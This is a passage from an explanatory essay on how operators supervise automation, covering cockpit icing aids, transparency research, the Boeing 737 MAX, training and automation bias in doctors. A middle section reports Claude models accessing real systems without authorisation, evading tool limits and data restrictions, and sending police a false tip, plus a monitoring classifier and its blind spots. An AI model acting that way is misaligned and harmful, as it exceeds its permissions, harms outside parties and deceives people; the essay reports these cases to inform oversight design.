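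Giving the reason is also difficult. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) noted that the ice sensors then in use mainly detected ice, and that its effects on the aircraft's performance and control were difficult to sense. Pilots therefore had no processed information about how much performance had declined. Bragg and colleagues were developing a "smart icing system" that would estimate those effects, operate the ice protection automatically and, in severe icing, adapt the flight controls, while keeping the crew informed.

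### Showing pilots an aid's changing confidence

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested whether seeing a decision aid's confidence helps pilots deal with icing. The aid used a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to help pilots detect icing and respond to it. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a simulator that moved like an aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other half saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence, including how it had changed over time.

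The pilots given updated confidence information had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

An overall reliability figure is not enough. Suppose an aid is right 95 per cent of the time in familiar conditions, which make up two-thirds of cases, and 50 per cent of the time in unfamiliar ones. Its overall reliability is 80 per cent. A pilot who knows only that figure will trust the aid too little in familiar conditions and far too much in unfamiliar ones. Given accurate figures for each condition, the pilot can follow the advice readily at 95 per cent and look for other evidence at 50 per cent.

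This is some of the best evidence for confidence displays, because the participants were experienced pilots and the outcome measured was a dangerous event rather than a questionnaire rating. But it is only one experiment, with 15 people in each group. The pilots also had 28 approaches to get used to the display, whereas a pilot on an ordinary route may go months without needing it. Both groups had the aid, so the comparison gives little evidence about whether pilots would have done better without it.

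### Does showing more help?

Koen van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, includes a systematic review that he published with two colleagues in 2024. It covers 17 controlled experiments in which people responded to a system's proposals, supervised it or only monitored it. The results generally favoured transparency, but the effects on situation awareness, workload and performance varied with the task, the type of system and how well the designers had built the information into the main display.

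Van de Merwe and his colleagues concluded that transparency is promising for people who respond to proposals or supervise, and that it does not add to their workload. They did not extend this conclusion to people who only monitor, who are probably the most likely to lose track of the automation. This may be because information is more useful to people who have to make a decision with it. If so, a better display can only partly replace the active role that Dettling and colleagues want operators to have.

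In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 nautical navigators to interpret information from a system that steers a ship away from collisions and groundings. The system's transparency affected the navigators' situation awareness and performance, but not their workload. Interpreting a display is only part of a navigator's job, so the experiment does not show how much attention they could give the display on a busy bridge.

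Skraaning and Jamieson found that nuclear power plant operators supervised better when they could see which automated components were running, how they worked and how they interacted, according to Vu and colleagues' summary of the work. The useful information here seems quite concrete, and an operator can use it to trace a fault without a general theory of how the automation reasons.

Skraaning and colleagues are much less convinced by the three-level model that Chen and others developed. They reviewed the experiments meant to validate it and found that performance only sometimes improved as the model predicts. The effects on workload were mostly weak, although one experiment found large effects on some dimensions. One experiment found several small effects on situation awareness in line with the model, while another found no effect.

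They also noticed that different designers put the same kind of information at different levels, sometimes within a single display. This makes the experiments hard to compare, because information labelled level 2 in one may be labelled level 3 in another. Chen and colleagues concluded from their own review that the model remains an effective tool for shared understanding and calibrated trust. The two positions are closer than they seem, since the model can be a useful checklist for designers even if nobody has shown that each added level improves performance by a predictable amount.

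#### Letting operators choose

If operators differ in how much they want to see, an obvious solution is to let them choose. A research group including the Australian psychologist Shayne Loft has studied this with a task in which participants manage several uncrewed vehicles and choose the best one for each mission. An automated adviser recommends a vehicle but is sometimes wrong.

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies with this task. Every participant worked with low transparency, with high transparency and with a version that let them choose between the two. With that version, they selected high transparency on 41 per cent of missions. Having the choice did not make their use of the advice more accurate than a fixed level did. High transparency did not improve accuracy over low transparency either, but it made decisions faster.

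When the researchers combined these results with their earlier work on the same task, high transparency did improve accuracy, and it also made decisions faster, lowered perceived workload and increased trust. The combined result is probably the better guide to whether transparency helps with this task, but the null result suggests the benefit is too small to show up every time.

Participants chose high transparency more often for missions that seemed difficult, but not for missions where a mistake would be more serious. This is a problem for designs that rely on operators to ask for details. Operators who ask only when a decision feels hard may approve an easy-looking one without checking it, even when a mistake would be serious.

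Tatasciore and colleagues also note that higher transparency can make people more inclined to agree with the automation. Average accuracy can hide this. Suppose an adviser is right 80 per cent of the time, and that people with little information accept 90 per cent of its good advice and reject 50 per cent of its bad advice. If they choose correctly whenever they reject bad advice, they are right in 82 per cent of cases. If more information leads them to accept 98 per cent of the good advice but reject only 40 per cent of the bad, their accuracy rises to about 86 per cent, yet they catch fewer of the adviser's errors. That would be acceptable when operators are choosing among similar vehicles, but not when a single uncaught error could sink a ship.

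### Explanations from systems that learn

In older automation, it is fairly easy to explain a warning. A ground-proximity warning sounds because the aircraft's height and rate of descent satisfy a rule that an engineer wrote, and the display can show the rule and the numbers. A neural network has no such rule to show, because its output depends on a very large number of values learned in training. Even its developers may not know which features of a case produced the output.

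Developers can still produce an explanation by using a separate method to estimate which inputs mattered most, or by asking a language model to explain its own decision. But a language model's explanation is another output of the same model, and it may give plausible reasons for the decision rather than what actually caused it.

Users can test an explanation by changing the supposed cause and seeing whether the output changes. Suppose an AI agent recommends a supplier "because it is the cheapest". If the user raises that supplier's price above the others' and the agent still recommends it, price was not the whole explanation. The agent might be favouring the first name on the list.

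Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, did something similar after several security incidents. Its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet. The obvious explanation is that Claude attacked real systems because it thought they were simulated.

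To test whether Claude Mythos 5 attacked the systems because it mistakenly believed they were simulated, Anthropic edited a transcript to include stronger signs that they were real. The model kept attacking them, although it acknowledged that real harm was now more likely. The mistaken belief therefore cannot be the whole explanation, at least in that case. The test does not identify the real cause, but it shows how a plausible explanation that nobody had checked could mislead an operator.

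A learned model's confidence can be wrong too. Confidence is well calibrated if, for example, the model is right in about 80 per cent of the cases where it reports 80 per cent confidence. A model can be well calibrated on cases like those in its training and badly calibrated on unfamiliar ones. If the icing aid showed 95 per cent in conditions where it was right only half the time, a pilot would be worse off with the display than with a general warning that the aid was unreliable in unusual weather. The benefit that McGuirl and Sarter found depends on the confidence information being accurate enough to act on.

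Designers can check this by grouping past cases by stated confidence and counting how often the model was right in each group. They could also show the operator the model's record, for example "right in 14 of the last 20 similar cases", which would be easier to interpret than a bare percentage. However, the record depends on a sensible definition of "similar" and will lag behind any sudden change. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) stress in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* that people need to adjust their reliance when a system's performance fluctuates or its advice conflicts with other information.

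The system can instead monitor how the operator uses it. In *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, Okamura and Yamada propose detecting poorly calibrated trust from people's behaviour, such as continuing to rely on a system in conditions where they would do better themselves, and then giving them a cue to reconsider. Their related work, published in 2020, found that people who received any of several kinds of cue calibrated their trust better than people who received none. Such cues take up less attention than a permanent confidence display, but the system still has to detect when its performance is poor.

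*Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human–Autonomy Teaming Task* (June 2026) uses a simulator to compare how different types of explanation affect performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and people's preferences. Researchers should measure these separately. An explanation that people like may raise their trust in bad advice as well as good, so neither preference nor trust is enough to establish that it improves performance.

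### When nobody finds out in time

With AI agents, the amount of activity is itself a problem. In coding sessions with Claude, Anthropic found that each user request led Claude to take about 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. A typical session had about four such requests. People made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. They delegate the details to save effort, and would save much less if they had to read about every action.

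But some of those details matter a great deal. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended behaviour by Claude. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

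One of them involved the Philadelphia police. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was running an automated test in which it had to make up tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the website gave no description of the perpetrator.

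The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them for investigation. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The spam label, rather than Anthropic's own monitoring, kept the tip from doing much harm.

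The test instructions told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny notes that they did not rule out submitting forms, so a monitor that checked only for clear breaches of the instructions might have missed the tip. A monitor that checked the consequences would have been better, because Claude was about to send strangers a message it could not take back. A person who saw the draft could have stopped it within seconds.

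Finding such cases afterwards is possible but slow. Anthropic's first search for the cybersecurity incidents covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four. The search had missed a set of transcripts, and the fourth incident, from January, was not discovered until August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan identified 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

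Anthropic has also built a safeguard that acts immediately, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A classifier, which is a program that sorts actions into categories, looks for models that aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment, or that unexpectedly get internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This design is sensible for serious breaches, but it would probably have missed the Philadelphia tip, because Claude was supposed to be using the internet and was not trying to escape. After the October cases, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches this kind of behaviour.

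### Always, on request or afterwards

Operators should always be able to see the system's current mode and action, its next important action, and whether it is working. They cannot be expected to ask, because someone who has not noticed a mode change has no reason to ask about it. For an AI agent, one line showing the current step and the next step with outside effects may be enough.

The list of constantly visible information should be short, however, because people can only handle so much at once. In one experiment, fighter pilots who had to deal with more than about eight to ten items of information could no longer combine them and still fly the aircraft properly. A driver or a hospital doctor may have a different limit, so designers need to test their displays with people who are also doing the rest of their job.

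The system should interrupt only when the operator may need to act, for example because something has failed, a limit is approaching or an action would be hard to undo. The agent that handles someone's letters can open files and prepare drafts without disturbing her, but it should stop before sending a letter that commits her to a large payment. A warning should include its cause if the right response depends on that cause, as with tail ice and wing ice.

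A system should show its confidence in a recommendation if that confidence varies from case to case, the designers have checked it against results, and the operator has an alternative when it is low. Otherwise, showing it mostly adds clutter or, worse, can give the operator a reason to trust bad advice.

The system can usually wait until the operator asks before showing longer explanations, the evidence behind a recommendation and the alternatives it rejected. But the uncrewed-vehicle studies suggest that people do not ask more often when the stakes are higher. For expensive or dangerous decisions, the system should therefore show the operator the most important evidence automatically.

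Some information is useful only afterwards. A pilot who has five seconds to follow a collision-avoidance command has no time to read how the computer chose it, but the crew and the airline may want to know once the aircraft is safe. An AI agent's full list of actions also belongs in a record that people can search later. Someone must have the job of searching it regularly and telling anyone affected, because the Philadelphia police could hardly have looked for a tip they did not know existed.

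## What should operators be taught about how the system works and fails?

A "TAIL ICE" warning only helps a pilot who has learned that a tail stall needs the opposite recovery from a wing stall. The display shows what is happening on the current flight, and pilots need training to interpret it. Few operators have time to gain the full understanding that the FAA's design standard recommends, and nobody fully understands a large neural network, so trainers have to choose what to teach.

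### Four kinds of training

Psychologists call a person's beliefs about how a machine works a mental model. Barshi, Degani and colleagues, in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, describe it as a simplified version of the machine and say it can fade without practice and get worse under stress. Different kinds of training build different parts of the model, for example when drivers learn to use adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front.

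The most basic training teaches drivers how to use the controls to set a speed, choose a gap and switch the system off. A driver who knows only this can notice that the car is going too fast and suspect a wrong setting, but he won't know that the system might not brake for a stationary lorry.

A driver who knows how a driver-assistance system reaches its decisions could work out that it may not brake for a stopped vehicle. Many of these systems use radar and disregard most objects that are not moving, because otherwise the car would brake for road signs and bridges. Training in the mechanism can prepare people for failures that nobody has listed, as long as the mechanism is simple enough to reason from.

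Reasoning takes time, though, and a driver approaching a stationary lorry at motorway speed has very little. Training in failures directly teaches him the dangerous situation, in which the car in front changes lanes and his own car speeds up towards the stopped lorry. If he has practised this, he will probably brake sooner, but he will be no better prepared for a failure that the course left out.

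The driver also has to be able to drive without the automation. He needs this skill to take over, and it helps him supervise, because someone who still judges distances for himself can tell when the car is following too closely.

A manufacturer may leave out most of this training when a new machine feels much like the old one, as Boeing mistakenly did with the 737 MAX.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing developed the MAX from an earlier 737 and gave it larger engines, which tended to push the nose up further when it was already high. MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, was meant to counter this by moving the tailplane to bring the nose down. Pilots also move the tailplane themselves, using thumb switches on the control wheel, to trim the aircraft, which means setting it to hold its attitude without constant pressure on the controls.

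According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the American accident investigators, MCAS acted when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted and one of two sensors showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. A single faulty sensor could therefore trigger it. The pilots could stop or reverse the tailplane's movement with their thumb switches, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later. Each command moved the tailplane by a fixed amount, whatever its position, so several commands could add up to more than the pilots could counter by pulling back on the control column.

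On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX took off from Jakarta with a left sensor that read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started as the aircraft left the runway. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings also disagreed with the first officer's. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The captain trimmed it back up, and the crew extended the flaps again for almost two minutes. After they retracted the flaps a second time, MCAS acted more than 20 times in six minutes. The captain countered it each time until he handed the controls to the first officer, who did not counter it enough. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

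The crew did not know that MCAS existed. Barshi and colleagues identify two facts about it that would have mattered. First, if the autopilot wrongly trims the nose down, pulling back on the control column stops the trim motor, but Boeing had disabled this cut-off while MCAS was active. The same action therefore failed in a situation that looked identical from the pilot's seat. Second, MCAS worked only with the flaps retracted. Had the flaps stayed out, MCAS would not have started again, and the flight could have landed safely. A pilot who knew this would have had a strong reason to leave them alone.

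Boeing had assumed that pilots would not need to know any of this. In its safety assessment, it expected them to readily recognise unwanted movement of the tailplane, whatever the cause, and immediately trim against it. If the movement continued, they would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off the electric trim. According to Flying magazine, this assumption led Boeing to omit specific training on MCAS.

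Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by moving the tailplane, but it did not simulate the sensor failure that would cause the movement. The pilots therefore had no stick shaker and no airspeed or altitude alerts. The tests showed how pilots respond to runaway trim when it is the only problem, whereas the accident crews had to recognise it amid several alarms that seemed to be about something else.

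Some evidence supports Boeing's position. A different crew had flown the same Lion Air aircraft on its previous flight, with the same faulty readings. After the tailplane had moved several times, they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain switched off the electric trim, switched it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. So the general procedure could work, though the crew took longer to find it than Boeing had assumed. According to the NTSB, the captain told an engineer after landing about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light. The NTSB's account does not mention the trimming, which would have been the most important thing to pass on.

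The crew in the second accident had more training, but knowing which switches to use was not enough once the aircraft was badly out of trim. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to use a revised procedure for runaway trim. When an Ethiopian Airlines MAX took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, its crew supposedly knew about MCAS and had gone over the procedure. They discussed the cut-off switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling back to hold it level. The flight data suggest that the electric trim was on again about half a minute before the end. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died.

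The FAA (2020), in its *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX*, lists the changes it required before the aircraft could carry passengers again:

- MCAS now compares both sensors, so one faulty reading should not set it off.
- It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep.
- It stops moving the tailplane while the pilots can still control the aircraft with the column.
- A separate monitor detects and shuts down wrong commands to the tailplane.
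- The alert for disagreeing sensors works on every MAX. Before, it had worked only if the airline had chosen an optional indicator.

Boeing also revised or added eight emergency procedures. Pilots now had to train in a simulator, which was not required when the aircraft was introduced, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Boeing 737 Max cleared by FAA to take to the skies again*.

Most of these changes reduce what the pilot has to know. The FAA decided that safe flight after a foreseeable failure of the tailplane system must not depend on how quickly the crew carry out a procedure. That seems right. Telling pilots about MCAS would probably have helped the Lion Air crew, but the Ethiopian crash suggests that the software also needed fixing.

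### Hearing about failures and experiencing them

The Ethiopian crew had learned about the failure but, as far as we know, had never had to deal with it. Psychologists in Berlin tested how much this difference matters.

Their participants supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised the alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. It could fail by giving no alarm or the wrong diagnosis. Participants could catch either failure by checking tank levels, gas flows and other readings themselves.

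In the first experiment, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey told all participants that the aid might fail, but only half of them saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. That half later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than the others did, but did not check the system any more often when the aid was silent.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, then tried the opposite. They again warned all the participants, all engineering students, but this time half of them trained with an aid that missed two of the ten faults. In the test that followed, the aid missed the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

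| Error in the test | Only warned | Warned and met missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second | 22% | 18% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The first row shows a large difference, even for an experiment with only 23 usable participants. The difference had almost disappeared by the second missed fault, because the participants who had only heard a warning had now experienced a failure too. People can evidently learn this lesson at work, but then their first failure happens during real operation instead of in training.

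Experiencing missed faults did not help participants catch the wrong diagnosis. They seem to have judged the alarm and the diagnosis separately. This is reasonable, since a system can be good at one and bad at the other, but it means trainers have to include failures of every important function. A user who has caught her AI agent overlooking an email may start checking her inbox but still trust its summaries of contracts.

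More checking would not have caught every wrong diagnosis. About a fifth of the participants who accepted a wrong diagnosis had looked at all the readings they needed to disprove it, but either misread them or gave them too little weight. They probably needed more practice at diagnosing faults without the aid.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review Manzey co-wrote, reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that simple practice cannot overcome complacency and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The Berlin results fit this if "prevent" means "eliminate". Experience of failures made some errors much rarer, but 18 per cent is still a lot of missed faults for a life-support system. The test was also on the same day as the training, so the experiment does not show whether the benefit would last for months.

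### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Courses for users of language models often give general instruction in what the models can do, how to write prompts and why to check the answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial, run in Pakistan in mid-2025, with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of such training. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had inserted deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

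Assessors who did not know each doctor's group scored the diagnoses and reasoning. Doctors averaged 84.9 per cent with unaltered advice and 73.3 per cent with flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. The doctors were free to ignore the advice and had other diagnostic resources available.

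The trial did not include doctors working without AI, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from bad advice lowering scores. If unaided doctors would have scored 79 per cent, for example, good advice raised scores by about six points and bad advice lowered them by about six. The trial also had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the 20 hours of training prevented a larger loss. The training clearly did not fully protect the doctors from bad advice.

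A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the cases again contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a green, amber or red rating for each case, averaged from three language models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the uncertainty was large (1.4 to 13.9 points).

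The doctors in both groups had already learned that language models make mistakes. The lights indicated which answers to suspect, much as the changing confidence display did for McGuirl and Sarter's pilots. General training may therefore be more useful when something in the case prompts people to apply it. However, the trial tested the benchmark figure and the lights together, so it cannot show that the lights caused the effect. The lights would also fail to flag a mistake that all the models made.

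### Does skill fade?

Operators who catch an error have to do the work themselves, and Bainbridge expected their ability to do it to fade. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested sixteen Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator with different amounts of automation switched off.

Most of the pilots could still keep to their assigned courses, speeds and altitudes when flying by hand, although only two of them ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. They had more trouble with the thinking that flying by hand requires. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, seven of the sixteen misjudged the point at which they had to break off the landing, and three went below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without a significant error.

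Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail and secretly disabled the system that would have announced the failures. Every pilot noticed that something was wrong with the altimeter, but five did not compare it with the others in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their altitude. When all the airspeed readings were wrong, fifteen of the sixteen slowed down until the stick shaker went off, and half of them set it off at least four times. The Lion Air crew faced a similar mixture of conflicting airspeeds and a stall warning, and also had to deal with MCAS.

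Seven pilots said they at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training, but they did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures. If so, the training may teach pilots to recognise those failures but not how to investigate an unfamiliar one.

The experiment does not directly show that the pilots had lost skill, because they had not taken the same test years earlier. Some may always have been weak navigators. The pilots whose thoughts wandered most from the flight also made the most navigation errors, as we would expect if pilots who follow along while the computer works keep their skills. But inattentive pilots might have navigated worse in any case.

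#### The endoscopists

A Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), did measure performance before and after four clinics introduced AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI pointed out suspicious growths on the screen, and the clinics used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction with those without AI in the three months after.

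The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study's design leaves room for other explanations. The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have affected the result. The workload changed, for example. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The clinics with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, which could partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more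 ordinary ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, a smaller share than before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors working without it had already become worse at detection from using it. But a general change, such as busier clinics or different patients, could also have lowered detection both with and without AI.

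Two other studies did not find a decline:

- *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), by Okumura and colleagues, followed one centre for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection without AI did not fall. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on the study, welcomes the result but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system.
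- Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent of examinations. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent while they had the AI, but after its removal they were no better than at the start, once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients.

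We should probably not conclude from the Polish study that AI rapidly deskills experienced doctors. A real effect is possible, but three months is a short time to lose a skill used for decades. If AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have looked less carefully on days without it, as Budzyń and colleagues suggest. Extra practice would do little about that. The Norwegian result matters for training in another way, because beginners performed better with the aid but learned nothing measurable from it.

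### Teaching people about a model that changes

A trainer could have explained MCAS on one page, but nobody can explain a learned model that briefly, and its developers discover many of its failures at the same time as its users. Knowing how a language model works leads to some useful expectations, such as that a confident tone is weak evidence of a correct answer, but it doesn't enable a doctor to identify which diagnosis is wrong. Trainers therefore have to rely less on the mechanism and more on the model's observed behaviour.

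#### Practice on known errors

The Berlin experiments suggest training operators on a mix of the system's real errors and correct answers, without telling them which are which. For a diagnostic model, the errors should include both diseases it missed and diseases it wrongly reported.

Such a collection contains only errors that somebody has caught. Testing can only partly reduce this problem. If a model makes no dangerous error in 300 representative cases, its true error rate could still be about 1 per cent. A doctor who uses it for 20 patients a day would then meet one such error a week. Trainees should know that the collection is incomplete, and they should practise the general method of checking an answer as well as studying the particular errors.

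#### Tested limits

The pathologists whom Hornbæk and colleagues describe wanted to know what data their network had learned from. Telling them is useful because it is often easier to recognise an unfamiliar case than to predict how a model will get it wrong. If nearly all the samples came from one type of scanner, a pathologist with a different scanner has a reason to check more carefully. The purpose of the design matters too. If the developers tuned a network to miss as few cancers as possible, it will probably raise more false alarms, and a pathologist who knows this will read an alarm differently.

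This works best for a model with a narrow job. A general language model will answer almost any question, and nothing on the screen shows which kinds of question it was tested on. An employer can set a limit itself, for example by testing an AI agent on routine orders and telling staff that nobody has tested it on disputes. This limit shows staff where to be most careful, but the agent may still fail on a routine order.

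#### Retraining after updates

An update can make a model more accurate but leave its operators' training out of date. Suppose a hospital keeps 500 old cases for testing. The old version gets 30 wrong, and staff learn to watch for those errors. The new version gets 20 wrong, but the old version got 12 of those right. Staff will waste time looking for 22 errors that no longer happen, and they will not expect the 12 new ones.

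The doctors' trials show how quickly this can happen. The first, in the summer of 2025, used ChatGPT-4o, and the follow-up used ChatGPT-5.1, so a course built on the first model's mistakes would already have needed checking against the second. Older automation had the same problem but changed more slowly. MCAS was in effect an update to an aircraft that pilots already knew, and Boeing extended it to lower speeds during development.

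A full course after every update would be expensive, and staff would soon stop paying attention. The hospital could instead run its saved cases on both the old and new versions before switching, and teach only the differences that could hurt someone. Staff could practise on a few of the new errors in a short session. If the update adds a function, staff also need to see that function fail, since the Berlin participants' caution about one function did not extend to another.

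All this requires the hospital to know when the model changes and to be able to keep the old version for a while. That can be difficult with an online service whose developer updates it without notice. While the hospital delays, patients also miss out on the benefits of the better model. If the new version fixes a dangerous error, the hospital should probably switch first and train people immediately afterwards.

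#### Regular work without the aid

Working without the model keeps a skill in use, and it is the only option here that model updates don't make outdated. It also lets the employer compare the model with unaided work. But the evidence that it preserves skill is mixed. After AI was introduced, the Polish doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without it, and detection in those examinations fell, whatever the reason. The Japanese doctors also worked both with and without AI, and their unaided detection did not fall.

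Practice also has to include the part of the job that the machine has taken over. Eleven of Casner's sixteen pilots sometimes switched off the autopilot, but they left on the flight director, which told them how to steer. None of them practised navigating without the flight computer, and many made mistakes in navigation. Similarly, a doctor who reads the model's diagnosis and then writes up the case herself is practising only the writing. To practise diagnosis, she has to commit to an answer before she sees the model's.

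Working without the aid can harm people if the aid is much better than the operator. In that case, doctors at a hospital could practise on old cases with known outcomes, or a doctor could decide first and see the model's answer before she treats the patient. Pilots can practise in a simulator. The sessions need unfamiliar problems, though, because pilots who had practised strange instrument readings in regular training did no better on new ones in a study by Casner and colleagues.

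## When should the operator decide whether to use the automation?

Good displays and training help operators judge when to rely on a machine, but that judgement is of little use if they cannot act on it. Billings wanted operators in command because they are responsible for the result. Sheridan objected that keeping a person as the final authority is not always safest. Whether operators should have the final say depends partly on which decision they are making, since there are at least four ways to control a system.

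| Decision | What happens if the operator does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the system on | It stays off | A driver turns on cruise control |
| Approve an action | The system waits | An AI agent asks before sending a letter |
| Veto an action | The system goes ahead | The agent will send the letter in ten minutes unless the user cancels it |
| Stop the system | It carries on | A pilot disconnects the autopilot |

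The middle column matters because operators who are distracted, asleep or unconscious do nothing. Approval is therefore suitable when waiting is safe, and a veto when delay is more dangerous than an occasional wrong action. On the ten-level scale, approval is level 5 and a veto is level 6.

*Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) describes a further level, 6.5, for emergencies. The system tells the operator what it is about to do, then acts at once. The operator has no time to veto the action but should be less surprised by it. A forced handoff, in which the machine gives a task back without asking, also leaves the operator no choice.

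### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

The usual terms for good and bad choices come from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. They define "use" as operators voluntarily switching automation on or off.

Misuse is relying on automation too much, so it includes complacency and automation bias. In 1995, for example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before it ran aground.

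Disuse is neglecting automation that would help, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers. Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms commonly cause disuse, and that these alarms often arise because designers overlook how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose a warning catches 99 per cent of real dangers and sounds wrongly on 1 per cent of safe flights. If the danger arises on one flight in 1,000, pilots will hear about ten false alarms for every real one. Pilots can therefore learn to ignore a warning that looks excellent in a laboratory.

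Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a function without enough regard for how this will affect people's performance. The operator is then left with whatever tasks were not automated, as Bainbridge complained. Abuse can also cause misuse and disuse. If pilots ignore the warning described above, for example, the manager who installed it is probably wrong to blame them.

Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues note in *A Framework of Automation Use* (2001) that research has often found both misuse and disuse. Telling operators to trust automation more, or less, would therefore correct one error and encourage the other. To tell which error someone is making, we need to compare how well the person and the machine would do in the same case.

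### When a choice improves the result

Suppose a doctor has a diagnostic aid. In ordinary cases, which make up 90 per cent of the total, the aid is right 95 per cent of the time and the doctor 80 per cent. In hard cases, the aid is right 40 per cent of the time and the doctor 75 per cent. The doctor can either accept the aid's answer or use his own.

| How the doctor uses the aid | Correct diagnoses |
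|---|---|
| Never uses it | 79.5% |
| Always uses it | 89.5% |
| Refuses it in 60% of hard cases and 20% of ordinary ones | 88.9% |
| Refuses it in 60% of hard cases and 10% of ordinary ones | 90.25% |
| Refuses it in every hard case and no ordinary one | 93% |

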